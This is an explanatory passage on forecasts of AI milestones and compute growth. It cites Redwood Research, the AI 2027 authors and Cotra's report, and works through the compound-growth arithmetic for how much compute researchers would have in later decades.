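Some more recent forecasts concern narrower milestones. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) extrapolated that AI would complete month-long tasks with 80% reliability in about four years, around when growth in compute would probably start to slow. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* gave the median forecasts of two people behind *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, for full automation of coding: 2029 and the early 2030s. If either milestone came two or three years later than forecast, AI companies would have to reach it while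 compute was growing more slowly.

Slower growth in the 2030s would still add a great deal of compute, because it would start from a high level. Growth of 56% a year multiplies compute 85-fold in a decade. The blog Cold Takes uses Cotra's report to argue similarly that even amounts of compute near the top of her range will probably become affordable this century. These arguments give a reason to expect progress eventually, but they are little help in predicting whether a plateau would end in 2035 or 2060.

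The price of computing matters most in the scenario that takes decades. If the compute a dollar buys grew 49% a year, researchers with a flat budget would have about 2,900 times as much compute after 20 years. If it grew 22% a year, which is half that rate on a logarithmic scale, they would have 54 times as much.
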